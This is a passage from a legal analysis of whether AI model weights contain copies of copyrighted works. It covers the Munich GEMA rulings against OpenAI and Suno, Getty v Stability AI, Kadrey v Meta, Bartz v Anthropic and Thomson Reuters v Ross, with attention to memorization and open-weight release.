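Both companies argued that weights cannot be copies. Suno relied on an EU Court of Justice decision that the taste of a cheese spread is not a work, because it cannot be identified precisely and objectively. Suno wanted the same test applied to copies, so that a song would have to be identifiable in the weights without depending on a particular prompt. The Munich court answered that the cheese decision concerns what copyright protects, not what counts as a copy of a protected work. A song is identifiable whatever the format of the file that contains it.

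That reply seems right about the precedent, but the comparison with MP3 files still has a weakness. An MP3 player doesn't need the lyrics to play a song, and it plays the same song every time. Suno's model produced its version of "Atemlos" among 176 attempts, and only after GEMA had entered all the lyrics. Suno therefore argued that a copy must be stable and repeatable, and that there is no such thing as a "parameter player". The court held that the law does not require repeatable playback. It considered the weights themselves to be the stable copy and attributed the variation to random choices made afterwards.

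This is a reasonable description of how such models work. Freshfields considers the distinction artificial and poorly explained, and doubts that a prompt which can give up to 176 different results proves that the weights contain a copy. But varied output is compatible with memorization, because a passage with an extraction probability of one half fails to appear in about half of all attempts. The more serious problem is that GEMA submitted only examples it had chosen, so nobody knows how often Suno's model reproduced the songs.

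The objection about the number of attempts has more force against Suno's liability for the outputs than against the finding that its weights contain the songs. If the melody of "Big in Japan" appears even once in 124 attempts, it probably came from the weights, because so many other melodies would fit the words. But the person who made those attempts was looking for the song and picked the best match. Freshfields argues that this, together with the detailed prompts, makes the user directly responsible.

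Freshfields also criticizes the court for relying on research papers and the parties' submissions without appointing a technical expert. It contrasts this with *Getty Images v Stability AI*, in which the English High Court heard extensive expert evidence and found no copies in the model. The Munich court said experts could not decide whether parameters amount to a reproduction because that is a question of law. It also found that Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation for the recordings.

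An expert could still have strengthened the factual finding by entering the lyrics of songs released after Suno trained its model, much as Cooper and colleagues test their methods on text that a model cannot have seen. If the outputs never came close to the melodies of those songs, chance and musical convention would be poor explanations for the six matches. The court considered the comparison between the songs and the outputs sufficient and did not ask for such a test.

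The theory is also limited in practice because it requires proof for each work. The Suno judgment takes 137 pages to deal with six songs. Freshfields expects the proof to become harder to obtain if companies install better output filters. Suno says it has already introduced filters that stop users from entering protected lyrics. GEMA replied that these prevent regurgitation at most and do nothing about memorization. Even if GEMA is right, a filter that leaves the copy in place can make it harder for an outsider to prove that the copy exists.

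### The appeals and the EU Court of Justice

Neither judgment settles the law. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the OpenAI case as pending before the Higher Regional Court of Munich (6 U 3662/25 e). Freshfields wrote in September 2026 that an appeal against the Suno judgment was likely, and that the Federal Court of Justice and the EU Court of Justice would probably also have to address the legal questions. GEMA can enforce the main orders in the meantime if it deposits security. Two more cases, about the children's book series *Der kleine Drache Kokosnuss* and *Das NEINhorn*, were already pending before the Munich Regional Court.

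The reproduction right comes from a European directive, so the EU Court of Justice has the final say on what it means. In the OpenAI case, GEMA asked the Munich court to refer questions to that court. A court of first instance can choose whether to do so, and the judges declined because they saw no doubt about the answers.

A Hungarian court did send questions to the EU court, in *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25), a publisher's case about Google's chatbot. The questions arrived in April 2025, and the case was still pending when Meese (2025) summarized the OpenAI ruling in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*. GEMA had complained that the Hungarian questions described the technology imprecisely, so an answer might not settle whether weights are copies. In September 2026, Freshfields still called it an open question in European law how far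 a reproduction requires fixation.

### A model that Germans can download

The Munich court has held that the weights of a model that has memorized one of GEMA's songs are a copy of the song when a company stores them on a server in Germany. If a developer outside Germany publishes such weights, it follows almost directly that downloading them to a computer in Germany creates another copy there. Responsibility for that copy is less certain. In the OpenAI case, the court described the maker of a copy as the person who technically brings it about, which suggests that the downloader is responsible. The developer might still be liable for enabling the copying.

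A German company that downloads the model and runs it on its own servers would be storing the song in Germany, just as Suno did, even though the company had no part in the training. GEMA could seek an injunction without proving fault. To get damages, it would have to prove at least negligence, and a company that did not know the model contained the song might have a better defense than OpenAI, which had known about memorization for years.

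The more obvious claim against the developer is communication to the public. The order against Suno covers "offering a model" separately from offering an application that uses one, and that wording would also describe a download page. But Suno's users never received the weights, so the court did not have to consider how the wording applies to a published file. In the developer's favor, the court remarked in both cases that weights may be a copy of a work without making it publicly accessible, if the work is hard to perceive. The first *Harry Potter* novel would probably count as accessible in Llama 3.1 70B, but a passage that would take more than 10²¹ attempts to obtain probably would not.

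Such a passage may not count as a copy. The court's test for fixation was whether the model can generate "statistically likely" sequences that reproduce the work. A passage with an extraction probability of 10⁻²¹ does not seem likely in that sense, although someone with full access to the weights can show that the model assigns it a much higher probability than comparable text. The court had no reason to set a probability threshold, because ordinary users had obtained all the works at issue.

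It is also unclear whether the developer of an open-weight model is liable for its outputs. The court held OpenAI responsible because it had selected the data, trained the models and was operating them. An open-weight developer also selects the data and trains the model, but someone else operates the downloaded copy. The court did not decide in either case whether selecting the data and training the model would be enough on their own.

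A developer who has published weights would also have fewer ways to comply with an order. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany in April 2025, before the judgment, and Suno says it has moved its weights out of the country. A developer cannot withdraw or move copies that people in Germany have already downloaded.

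## Getty Images v Stability AI: weights held not to be copies

On November 4, 2025, the English High Court held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, were not infringing copies of photographs belonging to Getty Images. Getty is an American company that licenses pictures to newspapers, advertisers and other businesses. The result looks like the opposite of the first Munich judgment, issued the same month. Unlike GEMA, however, Getty did not argue that the model contained its works. It relied on an English rule about imports and argued that the weights were infringing copies because of how Stability AI had made them.

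### The claims Getty dropped

Getty sued Stability, an English company, in January 2023. It alleged that Stability had infringed copyright by copying millions of Getty's pictures to train its model, and that the model's output also infringed copyright by resembling those pictures. The trial judge, Joanna Smith, explains what happened to these claims in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (Smith, 2025).

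The training claim depended on where the training took place, because English copyright law covers only copying done in the United Kingdom. Stability said all the training took place on Amazon's cloud servers in other countries. Getty eventually accepted that it had no evidence of training or development in the United Kingdom, and it abandoned the claim shortly before closing arguments.

Smith therefore made no finding about where the training happened or whether it was lawful. In a further ruling in December 2025, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (Smith, 2025), she formally dismissed the training claim. She had the order state that Getty had fought the claim as far as closing arguments and then abandoned it, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided it.

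Getty dropped its claim about outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts behind Getty's examples, which gave Getty most of what it could have won. According to The IPKat's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), a report on the opening of the trial, Stability counted only 13 images that seemed to reproduce Getty's pictures, and it objected to the prompts used to obtain them. But people who download the model can get around Stability's filters, as Smith notes elsewhere in the judgment when discussing pornographic images.

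University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that AI companies can avoid British copyright law by training their models abroad. This is true of the copies made during training, but Getty's remaining copyright claim concerned the weights, which had reached the United Kingdom.

### The rule on imported copies

If a printer abroad makes unlicensed copies of a novel, the printing is outside the reach of English copyright law. But someone who brings the books into the country to sell them may commit secondary infringement. Under sections 22 and 23 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the claimant must prove three things:

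- The defendant imported an "article" other than for private and domestic use, or dealt with it in certain other ways, such as possessing or distributing it in the course of a business.
- The article is an "infringing copy" of the claimant's work.
- The defendant knew this or had reason to believe it.

Section 27 defines an infringing copy as an article whose making infringed copyright. An imported article also qualifies if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. For novels printed abroad, a court asks whether the printer would have needed a license to print them in the United Kingdom.

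Getty applied the same test to Stable Diffusion, treating the weights as the article. Making them had involved copying Getty's pictures into storage and into the memory of the processors that ran the training. Getty argued that this would have been infringement if Stability had done it in England, and that the weights were therefore infringing copies when people in the United Kingdom downloaded them.

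This argument did not require proof of memorization. It would have covered every Getty picture in the training data, possibly millions, instead of only the few that someone could get the model to reproduce. That may be why Getty preferred it.

### Whether a file can be an article

Stability first argued that an article must be a physical object. It cited a legal dictionary whose examples of the word all referred to tangible things, and a case in which a judge said that a company imported its goods when they physically arrived. Getty replied that people also speak of news articles and the articles of a constitution.

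Smith agreed with Getty. She considered that the word has no clear meaning on its own, so she looked at the rest of the statute. Section 17 says that copying includes "storing the work in any medium by electronic means". In 1988 this meant floppy disks and magnetic tape, but English courts normally read a statute in the light of later technology. If only physical objects counted, authors would have no protection under these sections when someone deals in electronic copies over the internet. (The case about physical arrival concerned shoes, so it did not help Stability much.)

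The judge therefore held that an electronic copy in cloud storage can be an infringing copy, and so an article. She described such storage as having "no physical instantiation", which is technically doubtful, since a cloud consists of servers with disks. The Munich court relied on those servers when it held that OpenAI's weights fix the lyrics in a material form. Both courts still accept that a file on a remote server can be a copy.

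### Whether the weights were an infringing copy

Stability's second defense succeeded. The company argued that something cannot be an infringing copy unless it is a copy, and that its model weights had never contained any of Getty's pictures.

Getty replied that whether an article is an infringing copy under section 27 depends only on how it was made. It relied on *Sony v Ball* (2004), which concerned a memory chip that held Sony's work for a fraction of a second. The judge treated the chip as an infringing copy and remarked that the definition does not require the article to keep the copy. Getty inferred that an article can be an infringing copy without containing a copy of the work, as long as the copying happened while the article was being made.

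Smith read the case differently. The chip was an infringing copy only while it held Sony's work, whereas the weights had never contained a copy of the pictures. During training, the pictures were in Amazon's storage and in the processors' memory, and the training program adjusted the weights in response to them. In Smith's view, the finished weights were the product of patterns the model had learned from the pictures and did not store the pictures themselves.

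She also took "making" something intangible to mean producing the record that eventually enters the country, which here is the file of weights. It does not include the earlier process of working out what numbers the file should contain. Writing the file copies a photograph only if the photograph is somehow in the numbers.

Smith's reading keeps the rule within sensible limits. Suppose someone abroad writes a textbook using pirated books as sources, without repeating any of their wording. If copying during the work were enough, the textbook would seem to be an infringing copy of every source. Getty argued that a model is different because the copying happens as the model is made, with each step of training using the pictures to change the weights. Smith did not think this timing was enough to make the model an infringing copy.

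Getty still has a respectable argument from the wording of section 27, which defines an infringing copy by how it was made. Getty also warned that companies could avoid copyright by infringing abroad and importing the results. Smith replied that Parliament cannot have intended to include a model that is not an infringing copy. This is circular, because what counts as an infringing copy was the point in dispute.

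### How much of this conflicts with Munich

Much of the difference from the Munich rulings comes from what the claimants tried to prove. GEMA persuaded the court that its songs were in the weights, whereas Getty expressly accepted that Stable Diffusion was not a copy of its pictures and did not store any. Getty argued instead that section 27 does not require a copy, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes in *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects of gen AI*.

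The evidence was different too, because nothing before Smith showed that the model had memorized any of Getty's works. The experts on both sides did agree that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to pictures in its training data. They also agreed on a technical primer, which states that a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and some to memorize individual examples.

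One of the experts, Professor Brox, calculated that the weights could not hold all the training images. The full dataset takes up about 220 terabytes, whereas the weights file for the first versions of Stable Diffusion is 3.44 gigabytes, or less than one byte for each of the dataset's 5.85 billion pictures. But a file that size could easily hold a few pictures. Carlini's team recovered 109 training images from Stable Diffusion, and the Munich court rejected a similar argument about size from Suno.

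The model generated distorted versions of Getty's watermark, and Getty won part of its trademark claim as a result. The watermarks show that Getty's pictures were in the training data, but not that the model memorized any one photograph, because the mark appeared on so many pictures that a model could learn it as a general pattern.

In February 2023, a Stability employee wrote in an internal email that none of the models then in development could be released, because of problems that included "replicating logos, copyrighted artworks". The email suggests that better evidence of memorization might have existed for some works, but it does not mention any Getty photograph, and Smith used it only to decide what Stability knew.

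The kind of model probably matters as well. According to the agreed primer, duplication in the training data is presumed to be the main cause of memorization. Many websites print the lyrics of hit songs, so a language model may be trained on the same lyrics many times. Most photographs in an archive of hundreds of millions probably appear much less often in training data. Getty might therefore have had trouble proving memorization for more than a small part of its collection, even if it had tried.

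The courts still disagree on the law about how to describe the weights. OpenAI described its parameters as the result of learning, which the Munich court considered just another way of describing memorization. Smith distinguished learned patterns from a stored copy. If her description applies to every model, weights are never copies in English law, even when they can reproduce a whole book.

A narrower reading seems better, because Smith had just recorded that Getty did not allege memorization and that there was no evidence of it. On that reading, the owner of a memorized picture could still bring the claim that Getty did not. The judgment would help that owner, because it establishes that an electronic copy can be an article. The owner would argue that weights that can regenerate the picture store it "in any medium by electronic means". Smith did not address that argument directly.

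### The appeal

On December 16, 2025, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on all its grounds. She called the meaning of "infringing copy" a pure question of law on which reasonable lawyers may differ, and said the answer could affect software generally as well as AI models. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the law firm Burges Salmon expects a key question to be whether an intangible article must store an actual copy of a work to be an infringing copy. Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The High Court's interpretation stands unless the Court of Appeal overturns it.

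If Getty wins on the law, Stability will have little else to argue, because Smith also said what she would have found if her interpretation was wrong. Downloading the weights to a computer in the United Kingdom is importation, and the later versions may have been downloaded millions of times. It doesn't matter whether Stability or the user is the importer, since section 27 requires only that someone has imported the article. Stability distributed the weights in the course of business through Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It also knew that its training data came from the web without the owners' consent and included pictures with Getty's watermark.

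The judge reached the opposite conclusion about DreamStudio, the service through which people could use Stable Diffusion on servers abroad. Its users never receive the weights, so nothing is imported, as Getty accepted.

### Training abroad and offering the weights in Britain

A developer might train a model in the United States on unlicensed pictures and then offer the weights for download in the United Kingdom. If the Court of Appeal upholds Smith's reasoning, the developer does not commit secondary infringement merely because of how it trained the model. Its remaining risk comes from memorized works, whose owners could argue that the weights do contain copies. They could also claim that the developer is communicating the works to the public, which would not require proof that it knew about the copies. Reducing memorization before release would lower that risk.

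Stability could also win on appeal if the judges decide that an "article" must be a physical object, as Taylor Wessing (2026) points out. This is more likely if they are willing to consult the parliamentary debates on the 1988 Act, which Smith declined to do. A download could then not be secondary infringement even if the weights contained an entire novel, and the novel's copyright owner would have to rely on other claims, such as communication to the public.

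A win for Getty would expose the developer to claims from the owner of any picture it used in training, if the same training would have infringed copyright in the United Kingdom. It often would have, because the UK exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research. Removing duplicates or training the model to refuse requests would not be a defense, because the claim would not depend on what the weights contain. British companies that downloaded the model for their business could also be liable once they had reason to believe it was an infringing copy.

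The same developer could avoid secondary infringement by keeping the weights on servers abroad and letting British users reach the model through a website, which Taylor Wessing calls a work-around for Stability. Only a developer that published its weights would be liable under these sections, even if the training and the pictures were identical. A foreign developer that could not license its training data would then have a strong reason to host its model, or at least to block downloads from the United Kingdom.

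## Kadrey v Meta and Bartz v Anthropic: fair use in training

A developer that trains its models in the United States avoids English copyright law for the training copies, but it needs American law to permit them. In June 2025, two federal judges in the Northern District of California ruled that training language models on copyrighted books had been fair use. Judge William Alsup decided *Bartz v Anthropic*, about the hosted model Claude, on June 23. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the main American ruling on an open-weight model, Meta's Llama. Meta won mostly because the authors who sued it had relied on weak arguments and brought too little evidence for a stronger one.

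### Thirteen authors and their books

Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman, Junot Díaz and ten other authors sued Meta for training Llama on their books. Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of these books, including from "shadow libraries", websites that offer free books regardless of copyright. It had first tried to buy licenses, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But the rights to license books for AI training generally belonged to individual authors rather than publishers. In spring 2023, after the matter reached chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the downloaded books.

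Meta did not dispute that it had copied the books, so the case depended on fair use. Both sides asked for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide without a trial if no important fact is in dispute.

On the first factor, Chhabria found Meta's use highly transformative because it had a very different purpose from the originals. People read the authors' books for entertainment or education, and use Llama to edit emails, translate text or write code. Meta's commercial motive counted against it, but not enough to change the result on this factor.

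The second factor favored the authors, because novels, plays and memoirs are highly creative. Meta argued that it had used the books only for statistics about word order, word choice and grammar, but Chhabria replied that writers express their ideas through these elements. This factor rarely decides a case. The third factor favored Meta even though it had copied entire books, because a model learns more from a whole book than from half of one.

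Chhabria considered the fourth factor, the effect on the market, the most important. The authors said that Llama could reproduce text from their books, but he found the amounts too small to matter. They also said that Meta had deprived them of license fees for AI training. He rejected this as circular. Anyone who copies a work could have paid for a license instead, so if the missing fee counted as harm, copyright owners would win the fourth factor every time.

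### Market dilution

Chhabria thought the plaintiffs had neglected a much better argument, which he called market dilution. A model trained on books can help people produce huge numbers of new books quickly. Those new books may take sales from the books in the training data even if they copy nothing. He expected the damage to vary. Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson would probably keep its readers, while lesser-known ones might lose theirs. Romance and spy novels seemed more exposed than memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them.

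Meta and several law professors objected that outputs count under the fourth factor only if they infringe. Copyright normally lets anyone write a competing spy novel, however many readers it wins. Chhabria answered that a reader who buys a generated romance novel instead of a human-written one has still substituted one for the other. In his view, this kind of harm had not mattered in earlier cases because a single competing book does little damage, but a language model can generate millions.

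Alsup had rejected the same concern in *Bartz*. He compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which may also lead to an explosion of competing works. Chhabria is right that this comparison ignores the difference in scale, but scale alone does not explain why lawful competition should count as harm. His better point is that the model competes well because its developer copied the authors' expression. The proper baseline is therefore a world where developers train language models without copyrighted books. A model trained only on public-domain books might flood the market too, so authors have to show how much the copying adds to the competition they face.

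The thirteen authors had almost no evidence of dilution. They did not mention it in their complaint or their own motion, and one of their experts only briefly discussed reports of AI-generated books on Amazon. Chhabria asked whether Llama could write such books, whether they competed with a memoir by Silverman or a study of domestic violence by Rachel Louise Snyder, how many sales they took, and how much the copying had contributed. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on the authors' sales shortly after Llama 3 came out. Meta had the burden of proof because fair use is a defense, but the authors had no data to rebut this finding.

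The decision binds only these thirteen authors. Chhabria wrote that training on protected works without permission will be illegal in many circumstances, and that plaintiffs with better evidence of market effects will often win. The result did not depend on those remarks, and other courts can ignore them.

If other courts adopt the dilution theory, removing duplicates from training data will not help a developer much, because dilution does not depend on memorization. A company that hosts its model could reduce the harm by configuring the model so that it cannot produce book-length text, an option Chhabria mentions, but people who download a model's weights could undo such a limit. However, authors might find dilution harder to prove against an open-weight model. They would have to show that people used that particular model to write the competing books, and its developer has no record of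 what downloaded copies generate.

### The limit of fifty words

Chhabria dismissed the claim about reproduced text because of tests by experts on both sides. Meta had given its models additional training, or "mitigations", to stop them from outputting certain text from the training data, including copyrighted material. Its expert then used prompts designed to extract the plaintiffs' books, and no Llama model produced more than 50 tokens (words and punctuation marks, as the decision describes them). The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens in 60 percent of tests from the Llama model most prone to regurgitation, but conceded that Llama could not reproduce any significant percentage of the books. Chhabria concluded that the mitigations appeared to work and that nobody could use Llama to read the plaintiffs' books.

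Cooper and colleagues' measurements mostly support this finding for the plaintiffs' books. They recovered almost none of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, for example. But Llama 3.1 70B generated about 10,000 words of an essay by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another of the thirteen plaintiffs, almost exactly. The finding therefore does not hold for every plaintiff, and it fails completely for some books by authors outside the case, such as the first *Harry Potter* novel.

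The results may differ because the tests used different versions of Llama. Cooper and colleagues tested base models, which have not had this additional training. Meta publishes these too, so someone who wants a model without the mitigations may not need to remove them. The length of the tests could also matter. It is unclear from the decision whether the experts checked more than the next 50 tokens, and if they did not, they could not have found longer passages.

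Chhabria compared Llama with Google Books, a search tool that shows short snippets of scanned books. In 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that Google Books was fair use even though users could see snippets totaling as much as 16 percent of a book. But the snippets were scattered, and the court said that a coherent block of that size would raise a very different question. Ten thousand consecutive words of an essay are a coherent block, and with that evidence Coates would have had a much stronger claim that Llama can reproduce his work. He might still have needed to show that readers would use the model as a substitute, which could be difficult because running a model with 70 billion parameters is a laborious way to read an essay.

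### How much the free download mattered

The fact that anyone can download Llama had almost no effect on Chhabria's analysis. He mentioned as background that Llama 2 and 3 were free even for commercial use, and returned to the point when he considered whether Meta's use was commercial. He treated Llama as a commercial product despite its free license because Meta expected its generative AI products to earn between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. Releasing the weights for free therefore did not get Meta the more lenient treatment that noncommercial uses can receive. He did suggest that training a model for nonprofit purposes, such as medical research, might be fair use even if it caused some dilution.

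Publishing the weights did not count against Meta either. Chhabria did not discuss whether downloaders could get around the mitigations, or whether the weights contained any of the books. He postponed the plaintiffs' separate distribution claim, which concerned book files that Meta may have uploaded to other people while downloading from shadow libraries through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. A ruling on that claim would not necessarily apply to distributing weights.

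### Bartz v Anthropic and its settlement

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic over the books it used to train Claude. *Fair Use and AI Training* (Levi, Chiruvolu and colleagues, 2025) notes that Judge Alsup, like Chhabria, found training highly transformative on the facts before him. But Alsup ruled separately on how Anthropic had acquired the books. The company had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them, which he held to be fair use. It had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them in a permanent library, whether or not it used them for training. He held that this library was not fair use.

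Chhabria disagreed on this point. He thought a court must consider a download in light of its final purpose, so if training is transformative, downloading books for it is too. A developer that downloads pirated books for training therefore cannot be sure which approach another judge will take.

The authors did not claim that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books. Anthropic ran software between the model and its users to prevent this, and Alsup wrote that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. He assumed, as the authors contended, that the trained models retained compressed copies of their books, but this helped the authors little because no copies were reaching the public. The developer of an open-weight model can't make the same argument, because people who download the model don't receive the developer's software with it.

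Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated library. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per infringed work without proof of actual loss, and reserves the highest amounts for willful infringement. For the roughly 480,000 works in the case, the minimum would have been about $360 million. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, and to destroy the pirated files.

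The payments compensated authors and publishers for how Anthropic had acquired the books, not for memorization. A novel that Claude could recite would earn the same amount as one it had not memorized at all, and the settlement did not release claims about infringing outputs. The settlement gives other developers a reason to buy the books they train on, whether they publish their weights or host the model themselves, but no direct reason to keep weights private.

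### Thomson Reuters v Ross Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, which hears appeals from Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, became the first American appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), it held that Ross, a defunct start-up, had infringed copyright by training a legal search engine on headnotes from its competitor Westlaw. Headnotes are short summaries by Westlaw's editors of the points of law in a judicial opinion.

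Ross had hired a contractor to write roughly 25,000 training memos, each containing a legal question and several passages from judicial opinions, labeled by how well they answered it. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. The ruling concerns 2,243 headnotes that the trial court found they had plainly copied. Ross's search engine never showed users a headnote, because it answered questions only with passages from the opinions, which are in the public domain.

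The Third Circuit treated training as an intermediate step and looked at the purpose of the finished product. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the court called the use "minimally transformative at best" because Ross and Westlaw both help lawyers find relevant law. Ross relied on earlier cases that let software companies copy code to make compatible products. The court said that those companies had needed to copy, but that Ross could have written its questions from some ten million free judicial opinions. It found that Ross used the headnotes because doing so was easier.

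*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the court weighed the remaining fair use factors. The second slightly favored Ross because the headnotes were published and largely factual. On the third, Ross pointed out that it had taken less than 0.1% of Westlaw's headnotes, but the court held that this was still more than Ross needed and that each headnote was a complete work. The fourth favored Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's owner, because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw, and some law firms had already switched to Ross.

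The ruling's relevance to generative AI is limited. Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's system was not generative AI, because it created no new expression, and called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". In *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, Jahner (2026) lists further differences from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: the headnotes were not very creative, and Ross competed with Westlaw more directly than a chatbot competes with a novel.

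Interest groups have nevertheless begun to argue about the decision's wider meaning. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sides with copyright owners, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. The reasoning threatens a developer that trains a model on a publisher's material to replace that publisher's product, but it threatens general-purpose models less. Chhabria also looked beyond the training to the product in *Kadrey*, which favored Meta because Llama does many things that a novel does not.

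The same court had ruled more favorably for a website that reproduced protected text word for word. In April 2026, it held that UpCodes had probably made fair use of technical standards that are part of building codes, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. UpCodes republished the standards to tell people what the law is, and their owner had not proved that this replaced its own product. Whether a company shows exact copies to the public therefore does not by itself determine whether its use is fair.

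The Third Circuit's decisions do not bind the courts in California or New York, where many of the large AI cases are pending. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, still described the training question as unsettled on November 5. Claims about outputs are also moving forward. Lemley and Cooper cite two 2025 New York rulings that let authors and newspapers pursue claims that OpenAI's models had produced text substantially similar to their works. Those rulings did not address fair use and mean only that the plaintiffs would have a valid claim if they proved their allegations.

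### Regurgitation under the four factors

Regurgitation bears on the first factor because it can make a model look like a new format for the original work. The plaintiffs in Kadrey argued that Llama just repackaged their books, and Chhabria rejected this partly because Llama produced no more than 50 words of them. He added that training would be less transformative if a developer designed its model to generate works substantially similar to the training data. Accidental memorization of a few books probably does not change the purpose of a general-purpose model. A developer may have more trouble calling memorization accidental if it published the model knowing that it reproduces a certain novel.

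The second factor concerns the original work, so it is the same whether or not the model regurgitates that work. It can still affect how much a memorized passage matters, because a court would probably be more lenient about a table of building standards than about a chapter of fiction.

On the third factor, Chhabria suggested that how much a model makes available to the public matters more than how much its developer copied. On that approach, a developer can train on whole books as long as users get only fragments, and regurgitating long passages would weaken its defense. Avoiding regurgitation is not always enough, though. None of Ross's users saw a headnote, but the court still counted the third factor against Ross because its use was hardly transformative and it did not need the headnotes.

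Regurgitation matters most under the fourth factor. People who can get a book from a model may not buy it, and a plaintiff can explain that harm without the theory of market dilution. Courts also consider what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread, so a defendant cannot rely solely on the fact that few people currently extract novels from Llama.

### What the rulings leave open for published weights

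Lemley and Cooper note that no American court has yet decided whether a model that has memorized a book is a copy of it. If it is, a finding that training was fair use does not automatically cover publishing the weights. Chhabria insisted that courts must consider the rights of reproduction and distribution separately. A developer might therefore have a good defense for the copies it made during training but a weaker one for releasing weights that let other people reproduce the book.

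The courts also have not said which version of an open-weight model they would test. The experts in *Kadrey* tried adversarial prompts, but a downloader can also choose a base model, change the decoding rule or remove the mitigations by further training. A court could hold the developer responsible only for what the model does as released, or also for what people can easily make it do. The second approach would make Meta's mitigations a much weaker defense.

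Ross lost because it built a direct competitor to Westlaw. If Meta releases a general-purpose model and another company turns it into a legal search engine or a romance novel generator, it is also unclear whether a court would attribute that company's purpose to Meta when judging whether the original training was fair use.

Chhabria found only that Llama could not "currently" be used to read the plaintiffs' books. A better extraction method could make this possible after the weights are public, and no court has decided whether a release that was fair use on the evidence available at the time would still be fair use then.

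## Are weights copies in American law? The cost of distributing them

Even if training was fair use, a developer about to publish weights needs to know whether the weights contain copies of the books. No American court had decided this when Lemley and Cooper published their article in 2026, with more than 100 copyright suits over generative AI pending. On September 4, 2026, in one of the largest suits, OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organizations asked a federal judge in New York to decide questions of liability and fair use without a trial, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken. The first figure concerns outputs and the second concerns training copies. The case may not settle the question about weights,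 because the judge could rule on both outputs and training copies without deciding what the weights contain.

### How the statute defines a copy

Section 101 of the Copyright Act defines copies as "material objects, other than phonorecords, in which a work is fixed". (Phonorecords are objects that hold sound recordings, such as CDs.) Any method of fixing the work counts, including methods invented later, even if people need a machine to perceive the work. A work is "fixed" when its embodiment in the object is stable enough for someone to perceive, reproduce or communicate it for more than a "transitory duration". A file of weights can sit on a disk for years, which is long enough, but it is harder to determine whether the file embodies the work at all.

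Lemley and Cooper point out that the definition of "fixed" also requires the author's authority. If courts read this literally, an unauthorized object could never be a copy, and nobody could infringe copyright by making one. Courts have always ignored this flaw. Lemley and Cooper conclude that judges can't rely on the plain meaning of the text and will have to consider the law's purpose and how courts treated older technologies.

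Some early plaintiffs tried to avoid the question by calling the model a derivative work, an adaptation such as a translation or a film version. Writers suing Meta argued that Llama could not function without the expression it extracted from their books. In November 2023, the court called this "nonsensical", as Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts. A court in the same district dismissed a similar claim by artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI*. Other judges have rejected the claim that everything a model generates is a derivative work of its training data, most recently in May 2026 in a suit against the music company Uncharted Labs.

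These claims failed because a derivative work must be substantially similar to the protected expression in the original. Using the original to make the model isn't enough. An author therefore has to show that the model contains recognizable parts of a particular book, which means proving memorization.

### Ease of extraction as the test

Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to hold that a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort, though they don't much like that result. In an interview for The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), Lemley said he wasn't sure whether a model contains a copy of a book or a set of instructions for creating one on request. The distinction matters less under the test they expect, because instructions that reliably produce the book would count as a copy.

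They reach the test by comparing models with other software. Like the Munich court, they accept that a file with lost detail, such as a JPEG, is still a partial copy, so small errors in a model's version of a novel should not matter. The harder problem is that a model's output can change from one attempt to the next.

Video games vary too, because each player takes a different path. In the early 1980s, courts still held that games were fixed, because many of the sights and sounds recur however someone plays. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), an appeals court held that a company infringed copyright by selling files with new levels for an existing game, even though the files contained none of the game's artwork and only specified which images to display. The ruling supports treating instructions as infringing, although the images were stored in the game in the ordinary way. Lemley and Cooper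 contrast this case with *No Man's Sky*, a game that generates each planet when a player arrives. They think a court would probably say that a planet nobody has visited is not yet in the game.

At the other extreme, Microsoft Word can produce all seven *Harry Potter* novels, but only if the user types them. The distinction depends on how much of the text the user has to enter to get the rest out.

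A developer might also cite *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), in which an appeals court held that a garden is not fixed because it keeps changing. Lemley and Cooper think the decision went too far. In any case, a model's weights stay the same between prompts, and only the outputs vary.

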